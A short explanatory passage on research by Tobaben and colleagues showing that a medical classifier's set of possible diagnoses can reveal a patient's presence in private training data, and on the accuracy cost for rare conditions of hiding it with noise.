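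Tobaben and colleagues also found that a model can leak private information through its list of possible answers, not just its weights. If a medical classifier gains a new diagnosis because one patient had it, the list reveals that patient's presence in the data, however private the training was. To prevent this, a developer can use a public list of diagnoses or add noise to the decision about which ones to include. With noise at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, a class with fewer than 13 examples has at least a 99% chance of being left out. The model then can't learn that class, so protecting patients with rare conditions in this way can also prevent the model from diagnosing them correctly.
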